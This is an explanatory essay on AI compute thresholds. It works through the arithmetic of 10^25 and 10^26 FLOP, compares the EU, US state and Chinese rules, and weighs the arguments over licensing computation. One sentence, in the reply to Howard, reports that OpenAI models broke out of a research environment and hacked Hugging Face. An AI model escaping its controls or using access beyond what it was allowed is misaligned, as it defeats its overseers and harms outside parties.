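# Regulating Computing Power: Compute Thresholds and the Precedents for Licensing Computation

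## Computing power and the AI laws that count it

Companies train AI models by running very long calculations on specialised chips. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to run these calculations. Since 2023 several governments have written rules that apply to an AI model once its training has used more than a set amount of calculation, called a compute threshold. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, ten times as many.

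Some critics of compute thresholds want governments to leave computation alone. They argue that no state has ever required a licence to compute, and that mathematics, statistics, databases and software all developed without one. Others accept that powerful AI needs rules but would base them on what a model can do, the company behind it or how it is used. Defenders of thresholds reply that crossing one only triggers duties such as reporting or testing and forbids nothing. Who is right depends partly on what gets counted and what a developer has to do once the count passes the threshold.

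### FLOP, FLOP/s and the stages of training

The unit in all of these rules is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The American rules also count arithmetic on whole numbers, so they refer to "integer or floating-point operations". FLOP measure the amount of work done, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measure how fast a machine does it, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore applies however long a machine takes to reach it.

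A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts them. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Post-training adjusts the weights further, through fine-tuning on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The weights stay fixed, and a single answer takes very little computing power, though a popular service produces a great many of them.

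Training compute is the total for pre-training and post-training together. California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York and Illinois copied the phrase. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the 10^26 threshold, though neither stage does so alone.

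Operations spent on inference do not count towards any of these thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 and the UK's non-statutory code, and found that none of them addresses inference. This leaves a gap, because a developer can also improve a model's answers after training, by letting it reason at greater length or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Tests in *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), showed that raising the limit on an AI agent's compute changed both how capable it appeared and how hard a task it could solve. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, and perhaps 10^24 in a model that samples and reasons at length. These figures are not measured, but a model trained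 with 10^24 operations would fall well below both the 10^25 and the 10^26 thresholds.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, opens a similar gap, since the new model gains some of the stronger one's ability with far fewer operations of its own. An earlier version of New York's bill had a separate tier for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but legislators dropped it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI safety frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, offers a likely reason: a rule that names one technique doesn't cover later ones.

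### What 10^26 operations takes

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in recent years, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that training uses. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. A sustained speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 40% of the peak, is a reasonable working figure. From there the cost of a run at the American threshold is simple division:

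- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours ÷ 100,000 chips = about 694 hours, or 29 days
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = about $140 million

A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes a tenth of that, or about 7 million chip-hours and $14 million. On 10,000 chips, it would last 29 days. A run of 10^23 operations, a figure that also appears in the rules, costs around $140,000 and also takes 29 days on 100 chips, so a well-funded university group could manage it.

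These numbers are rough. They are proportional to the price of a chip-hour, so at $3 the 10^26 run costs about $210 million, and a less efficient run costs more. They also leave out salaries, data and the experiments before the final run. Still, they are fairly close to what lawmakers had in mind. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, paired its 10^26 threshold with a compute cost of at least $100 million.

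Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Running together at the same sustained speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in a little over four hours. A run at the threshold is a very large purchase for one company, but it would use about 0.05% of what the world's AI chips could do in a year.

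The same estimate shows why it matters to distinguish FLOP from FLOP/s. People write both as "FLOPs", and an otherwise careful CSIS comparison mistakenly gives the unit in the American thresholds as operations "per second". A machine that ran at 10^26 FLOP/s would be roughly 15,000 times as fast as all 16 million of those chips combined, so a law that covered only such machines would apply to nobody.

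One rule did use a speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required owners of computing clusters to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s for training AI. That is the peak speed of the 100,000 H100s in the example above.

### General computation

General computation means calculation of any kind on an all-purpose machine, such as a weather forecast, a payroll, a bank's risk model or a search for prime numbers. The critics' historical claim is mostly about general computation, and none of the thresholds in this area applies to it. The three state laws cover only a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A climate simulation that used 10^27 operations on the same chips as a foundation model would fall outside these laws, as would a narrow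 AI system that only predicted the shapes of proteins.

Biden's cluster rule came closest to regulating general computation, because it applied to machines that owners might have used for things other than training AI. But a machine's capacity for training AI still determined whether the rule covered it.

### Reporting, registration, licence, cap

Rules that share a threshold can impose very different requirements. They can be sorted into four grades, from the lightest requirements to the heaviest.

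Under a reporting rule, a developer can carry out an activity freely but must hand over or publish information about it, such as test results, safety plans or accidents. Registration requires the developer to notify an authority of the activity itself, so that the authority knows who is doing it, but the developer does not have to wait for permission. A licence is official permission that a person must obtain before starting the activity. A cap is a limit above which the activity is forbidden to everyone.

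Registration and licensing can look alike in a statute, since legislators write both in the form "no person may do this without that". The test that separates them is whether an official can refuse. If filing a complete form is enough, the rule is registration, however stern its wording. If an official examines the application and may turn it down on the merits, the rule is a licence. (Driving is the familiar case: the state registers the car and licenses the driver.)

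| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status, December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | Reports to the federal government on training plans, safety tests and clusters | Revoked January 2025 | Reporting |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission; model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Registration, with further duties |
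| EU AI Act, lower tier (Commission guidelines, 2025) | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | As above | Reporting |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports to the state | In force since January 2026 | Reporting |
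| New York RAISE Act | As California | Much as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Registration |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As California | Much as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and an independent audit | Signed July 2026; filing from January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | Registration |

The 10^26 figure entered American policy through Biden's order, which CSIS describes as still the reference point for most state bills. Companies had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training, and cluster owners had to disclose where their machines were. The order therefore resembled a registration system, but it gave no official the power to stop a training run. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

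Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and a model with such capabilities is classed as posing systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or the provider learning that it will. Training and release can continue in the meantime, so this is a form of registration. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The power to pull a model for breaking the rules is serious, but a licence would also require the provider to get approval before starting.

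The European threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 when Ansari listed the regimes in September.

The American state thresholds are ten times as high as the threshold for Europe's upper tier, so they cover far fewer models. Using Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, CSIS counted about eighteen models above the European threshold of 10^25, of which three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were also above the American threshold of 10^26. These are outside estimates, since developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training.

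### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the obligations. A frontier developer with less revenue, such as a start-up, must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it does not have to write a safety framework or file a disclosure statement. The million-dollar penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers.

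California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident that involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law clearly falls in the reporting grade, since developers write their own frameworks and no state official has to approve them.

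One section of New York's law is worded like a licence but amounts to registration. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text that gave the RAISE Act its final form, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. On its face, this makes filing a condition of training as well as release. But the statement consists of the developer's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people, and the section contains no safety test and no power to reject a complete filing. A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is under 0.3% of the cost of the 10^26 run worked out above.

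The office that runs the scheme prescribes the form, may ask for further information, and can write additional reporting rules, so a future superintendent could make the filing long and tiresome. But turning the filing into a licence would require a legal ground for refusal, which the legislature has not supplied.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same filing section as New York's law, but requires renewal every year instead of every two. It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028, which Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* identifies as the first such requirement in any state. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, which includes following the company's own framework, and the company publishes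 the result within 30 days. A bad audit can lead to embarrassment and a fine, but unlike the refusal of a licence, it does not stop the company from training or releasing anything.

No federal compute threshold is in force. The executive order Trump signed in June 2026 contains no compute figure, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes the order's testing framework as voluntary, with no mandatory preclearance. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by late November, according to Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam.

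### Licences to train, and China's filing rules

No country's law in force in December 2026 appears to require a licence to train an AI model or to cap training compute. Compute caps have so far only been proposed, mostly by people who want frontier development to stop. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for the most capable models in 2023. According to CSIS, the strictest state proposals then failed, while the modest ones, which mostly wrote existing company practice into law, passed. The United States does require licences to export advanced chips, but these do not restrict how domestic developers train models.

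China has the closest thing to a licence, but it applies at a different stage. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, cover services open to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice the regulator applies this requirement to almost any public chatbot.

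The procedure is stricter than registration, although its Chinese name translates as "filing" or "record-keeping". A provider sends its provincial internet office documents on its training data, its content filters and its own safety tests. Under a 2024 technical standard, it should keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for those tests. Officials then test the model themselves. The service can open to the public only after they accept the filing, and the regulator publishes lists of accepted services. The procedure is a licence to offer a chatbot to the public in the sense that officials can refuse, and they examine most closely what the chatbot will say about politics.

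The Measures contain no compute threshold, so a small model needs the same filing as a huge one. They also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Under these rules, a Chinese company can therefore train a model of any size without permission and needs the regulator's acceptance only to launch it.

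## The case against licensing computation

Licensing became a serious proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for it. According to Brookings, he proposed a federal agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could withdraw the licence from developers who broke safety standards. That summer the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, discussed licences for developing the most capable models. Critics objected that calculation is the wrong kind of thing to license and that a licence would help the companies asking for one.

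### Statistics, wheels and spreadsheets

Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, describes artificial intelligence as a set of statistical methods, ranging from programs one engineer could write in a night to ChatGPT. He argues that licensing it would be "like regulating statistics itself", and that officials would have to go into nearly every company and supervise the formulas its staff write. Chau adds that the law already deals with general tools by punishing people who misuse them, such as someone who uses the programming language C++ to hack, while leaving other C++ programmers alone.

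Stuart Buck, a former regulatory lawyer, extends the comparison in Good Science's *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, written during the debate over California's SB 1047. Buck says that, to a statistician, today's neural networks are layers of regression with some extra steps. He points out that ambulances and tanks both have wheels, but no government has set up a National Wheels Committee, and that a National Committee on Spreadsheets would be an odd response to financial fraud. He finds "nothing here that would typically make sense to regulate directly" in maths, software and data.

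In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, distinguishes making a model from using it. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, and can do nothing until somebody connects it to something. It would follow that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

Taken literally, the comparison with statistics and spreadsheets does not apply to a rule that starts at a very high number of operations. An ordinary regression on a million people with a hundred variables each takes about 10^10 operations, so 10^26 operations would be enough for ten million billion such regressions. A full Excel worksheet has about 17 billion cells, and a machine that recalculated every cell once a second, at one operation per cell, would need more than 180 million years to reach 10^26 operations.

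Buck concedes that SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act define their targets much more narrowly than "AI", but offers a second comparison: regulating AI by counting operations is like policing wire fraud by the kilowatt-hours an office building uses. This is a better argument, but it rests on an empirical claim. Electricity use reveals nothing about fraud, so the comparison fails if training compute reveals something about what a model can do, however mathematical the model is.

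Buck's wheel example also has a weakness, because although no state licenses wheels, states do register cars and license drivers. A critic of licensing therefore has to show that a trained frontier model is more like the wheel than the car. Buck answers a related objection, that the brain is also "just math" and can still do harm, by saying that the law regulates people's conduct and has never set up a National Synapse Committee. This answer supports rules on what a finished system does, but it leaves open whether those rules should start before or after release.

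Howard's premise looks weaker than it did in 2023. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Howard could fairly reply that running a model inside a laboratory is already a use of it. But then a law on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, which is much closer to regulating development than Howard intended.

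The claim that no government has ever licensed calculation underlies all these comparisons. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that no government should start, since every existing licence was once new. People who cite the lack of precedent may mean that the burden of proof falls on the regulator, that no single agency can cover a tool with so many uses, that officials have no experience of judging calculations, or that one licensing requirement leads to more.

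### The burden of proof

Supporters of "right to compute" laws argue mainly from a presumption of freedom. The Mackinac Center quotes Taylor Barkley, a policy director at the Abundance Institute, as saying that "the government must justify restrictions, not the other way around." In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Barkley describes the computer as an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus and the slide rule, and the freedom to use one as an extension of rights people already have. Abundance Institute staff have argued for these laws in several states. Montana passed the first in 2025, and the Mackinac Center lists bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina.

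Most defenders of compute thresholds could accept that presumption, because it only determines who has to make the case, and the case may still succeed. Barkley agrees that a restriction can stand if the government shows a compelling interest.

The disagreement is therefore over how much proof to require. A government could probably meet the standard today if plausible evidence of serious risk is enough, but it will struggle if it must show that its rule is the narrowest one that would work, because the harms it fears most have not happened. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI laboratories have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

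The same presumption applies to a reporting duty, and Barkley counts Biden's 2023 order, which only required reports, as an encroachment. But the state should need less justification for a smaller imposition. Requiring a report on a $140 million training run takes away far less freedom than having the power to forbid the run.

### One regulator for every use

Chau quotes the economic commentator Jim Pethokoukis, who said that "having a department manage AI is like having a department manage the economy". Reason (2023) likewise argued that a new agency could interfere in nearly every sector. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes a more technical version of the argument. It argues that many agencies already have authority over AI in their own fields, so adding a "super-regulator" would create overlapping or conflicting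 jurisdiction. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, already examines AI in medical products.

This objection is strong against an agency responsible for "AI" in general, but much weaker against one responsible for a short list of models and dangers. An office would have no reason to supervise a bank's fraud-detection software if it only tested whether the few models trained with more than 10^26 operations could help with biological weapons.

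The argument still partly holds, because a general-purpose model has many uses, and an official who refuses to license it affects hospitals, schools and software companies with one decision. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the company could not check its users' citizenship and so blocked everyone. The order concerned national security, but it stopped every other use as well. A reporting duty does not have this effect, because people can keep working while an official reads the report.

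### Judging a calculation

Licensing proposals usually borrow from drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper from Harvard, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this method would work for AI without changes. They define approval regulation as requiring the developer to carry out a minimum of experiments, with the government basing its licensing decision at least partly on the results. That suits a pill, which has a fixed formula and can be tested on patients against a known disease. With frontier AI, the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm, and the risks may be transmissible.

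Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, make the product even harder to define. Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, objected that SB 1047 asked developers to give assurances, under penalty of perjury, that would hold even after other people had changed up to a quarter of a model's weights. Changing fewer than 0.1% of the weights can transform a model's behaviour. Howard compares the requirement to holding a microwave manufacturer responsible for every microwave a customer rebuilds. No manufacturer would then sell microwaves, and people would have to take their food to a microwaving service.

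A licensing authority needs grounds for granting or refusing a license, so its lack of knowledge is a serious problem. That lack need not be permanent, and it is a reason to favor a reporting duty. Ho and co-authors (2024) compared the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned against rushing into heavy regulation. The Stanford brief recommends incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, because these let officials learn about the risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff or expertise.

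Some of the best-known opponents of licensing favour disclosure. In June 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay against licences, and sixteen days later they published a demand that companies selling generative AI release transparency reports. Howard also supports disclosure, at least when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

American officials have begun to gain experience judging frontier models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's most powerful models had both received the government's go-ahead before wide release, after negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another. This weakens the objection that no agency has ever judged a frontier model, but it supports the complaint that the process has been haphazard.

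### Where the line goes next

Buck's complaint that lawmakers pulled the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds "out of thin air" matters most for the slippery-slope argument. If nothing special happens at a given number of operations, no principle stops a later official from choosing a smaller one. The legal research institute LawAI replies that most characteristics are continuous and governments have to draw lines anyway, as they do with speed limits. It accepts that the thresholds will go out of date and need revision, but officials who can revise them can also lower them.

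A well-meaning regulator might also want to lower the threshold. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Normal Tech, June 2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same performance took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. If language models followed that curve, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2 × 10^24 seven years later, and the run would cost around $3 million instead of $140 million. A regulator who wanted to keep control of that ability would have to lower the threshold and monitor far more computers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to lead to "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and to gain a few years' delay at most.

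The regulator could instead stop controlling the older ability and watch only the newest models, raising the threshold as those models use more computing power. That would work for a law meant to give early warning of new dangers, but not for one meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation.

Compute thresholds have had a short and mixed record since 2023. Biden's threshold was eliminated after fifteen months. The European Commission, not the legislature, chose the figure of 10^23 for the AI Act's lower tier. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would start at 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws.

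Licensing can also expand to cover new subjects, such as what models say. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, predicted in November 2026 that a federal department with power to approve models would go on to demand changes over "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought". China's filing procedure for chatbots shows that a government can use approval in this way, but that procedure did not develop from a compute threshold.

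Of the four arguments, the risk that reporting will lead to licensing counts most against a reporting duty. A reporting law creates an office, a form and a list of companies, and the legislature only has to add a ground for refusal to turn it into a licensing law. But the legislature would still have to pass that amendment, and politicians who want the power to block models are already seeking it directly. Freedom Bunker describes Senate negotiations on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court. It also cites the platform of Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, who wants an agency that can inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown.

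### Licences and incumbents

The other main objection, that licensing favours large companies, would hold even if licensing had plenty of precedents. A licence takes money and time, which large companies can spare more easily. Suppose that compliance costs $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so the cost would be less than 0.01% of its revenue. For a firm with revenue of $50 million, it would be 10%. Established companies can also influence the licensing body, and they gain if it is slow. Howard thinks that a board deciding who may build the most powerful models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and so a very attractive one to capture.

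Some historical evidence supports this case, as does research on occupational licensing. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes and approved no new trunk carrier (an airline for the main long-distance routes) in 40 years. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) reports a survey of American workers in which 29% needed a government licence for their jobs. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers without one. Government certification, which vouches for people's skills without keeping others out of the work, was associated with a much smaller gain. Part of the 18% may reflect ability that the survey did not measure, but the contrast suggests that the power to exclude raises pay more than the credential does.

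Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides evidence on the effects of rules less strict than a licence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as providers of advertising and analytics tools, before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, though the effect on advertising suppliers lasted. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

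These findings are a warning that ordinary duties can hurt small firms, but they apply imperfectly to AI thresholds. The GDPR covers a two-person app developer as well as Google, while the American state laws put most of their duties on large developers. Neither study can show the effect of a data protection law that exempted almost everyone except the largest platforms, which would be the closest comparison.

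Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of seeking regulation that favours incumbents. The Decoder reported his first accusation, that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that by March 2026 he was accusing it of wanting "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". In August he criticised a proposed standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He said it would test and approve models before release.

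Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month that the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had earlier argued that simple national standards could protect smaller firms.

The dispute became more concrete in October, when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked. Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. He objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. That may overstate the gap, since outside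 estimates put only three models above 10^26 by May, though newer ones may have gone much further. But the word "eventually" is fair, because a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the prices used earlier, and that cost falls as chips improve. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies every year, even if officials never change it.

A revenue floor prevents most of this. According to Baker Botts, the June 2026 framework on which the bill builds applied to developers of very large models only if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the final bill keeps those conditions, a start-up could train a model far above 10^25 without being subject to the rules. The exceptions would be the few young companies that raise billions before they have a product. Sacks concedes in his post that some of the bill's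 ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so this part of the dispute is about where to set the thresholds and whether they keep up with falling costs.

The draft bill would also not require a licence. Developers would test their models, publish reports and admit outside evaluators, but could release a model without permission. To stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Sacks's label, "FDA for AI", fits other proposals better. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) lists government authority to prevent training and releases among Amodei's principles of 30 November.

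Advocates of strict regulation criticize the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thinks that Anthropic's business interests won out. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that the bill could override stronger state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company took the risk threshold from California law and would reconsider it. Sacks thinks the bill burdens Anthropic's rivals, and Hashim thinks it barely burdens Anthropic. Both could be right if the bill covers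 smaller firms, since a fixed cost that is trivial for a large company can be heavy for a small one.

Kahn defends regulation in general by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison isn't very close, because a restaurant doesn't need official approval for each new dish, and opening one costs far less than a frontier training run. High training costs already limit the field to a few companies, and a licence would matter most for the few just behind them.

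Narayanan and Kapoor regard concentration as a safety problem too. When thousands of applications run on one model, they share its security flaws, and if employers all use that model to screen applicants, the same person can be rejected by all of them. They also argue that licensing is impossible to enforce, which seems to conflict with the claim that it would shut out competitors. Both claims could hold if licensing deterred law-abiding start-ups while criminals and foreign laboratories trained models anyway. But much of the competition would then continue abroad or underground, so a stronger case that licensing would fail weakens the case that it would create a monopoly.

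High thresholds and revenue floors don't address the concern about open-weight models. Townhall names Meta, which publishes open models, as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, and Meta is too large for any revenue floor to exempt. If a licence required assurances about copies that other people had altered, as Howard says SB 1047 did, Meta could not honestly give them. Start-ups that build on Meta's models would then lose access to them, even though the licensing law did not apply to the start-ups.

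## The case for using training compute as a legal trigger

The complaint that AI law would regulate statistics and spreadsheets is fair when a law defines AI by technique, as the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act did in April 2021. The Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) explains that the draft counted software as AI if its makers had used a method on an annexed list and it could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list covered machine learning, but also statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. A shop's spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales and predicts next month's would have counted as AI, and so would a program that plans delivery routes. The heavier duties applied only to high-risk uses, so the shop would have had little to do, but those uses included credit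 scoring, so a bank that scored loan applicants with an equally ordinary formula would have had many duties.

Critics objected that the list covered conventional software, and negotiators dropped it. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), a compromise draft moved the techniques into the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of an EU law. The recitals named logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, as machine learning. The final definition names no technique. It covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Conventional software can satisfy the rest of the definition, so whether a system is covered depends almost entirely on the word "infers".

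The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude databases that sort and filter records, standard spreadsheets, sales dashboards, statistical tests on opinion polls, and forecasts that only repeat a historical average. They also exclude systems for improving or speeding up established methods such as linear and logistic regression, partly because people have long used those methods. The boundary is awkward in places. The definition covers an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which runs on rules that people wrote, but not a chess program that searches through possible moves by fixed rules, even though search methods count as AI techniques. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

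The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that a method's age is irrelevant to whether it infers. The ICCL reads the exemption as covering regression only when it aids optimisation, so regression remains covered by the law when an office uses it to decide who gets public assistance.

The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders often do it with logistic regression, which yields a scorecard. In Poretschkin and Naeven's example, an applicant gains 5 points for a monthly income of 10,000 or more and loses 29 for having paid 30 to 59 days late at least twice. In their analysis, whether the scorecard is AI depends on how much the data shaped the formula. If an analyst fixed the formula and only the numbers in it came from the data, the scorecard may fall outside the Act. If a program also chose which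 variables to keep, the answer is unclear. If the program built the whole structure from the data, as with a decision tree, the system is probably AI. Two banks could therefore use identical scorecards and have different legal duties because one let a program pick the variables.

The definition can also leave out harmful systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) warns that the definition could exclude programs that use fixed rules to decide who is eligible for a benefit, even if the rules are bad.

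Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. Schuett lists six tests for a legal definition: it should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. Existing definitions of AI failed the first three tests and clearly passed only the last.

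A compute threshold has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is precise, a company can apply it from its own records, and it leaves out nearly all software. Fitting the bank's scorecard takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so under a threshold that high nobody needs to ask whether the scorecard infers anything. Defenders consider this the threshold's main merit. It is much less flexible, since a number that suits the models of 2023 may not suit those of 2028. Legislators also still need to define an AI model, but so few projects come anywhere near 10^26 operations that doubtful cases should be rare.

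### Why count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, argue that training compute, though not dangerous in itself, is a usable sign of what a model might do. As developers increase compute, together with data and the number of weights, a model's error at predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. As the error falls, the model usually gets better at real tasks. A more capable model can also do more damage, because it gives more help to people who misuse it and because more people depend on it when it fails.

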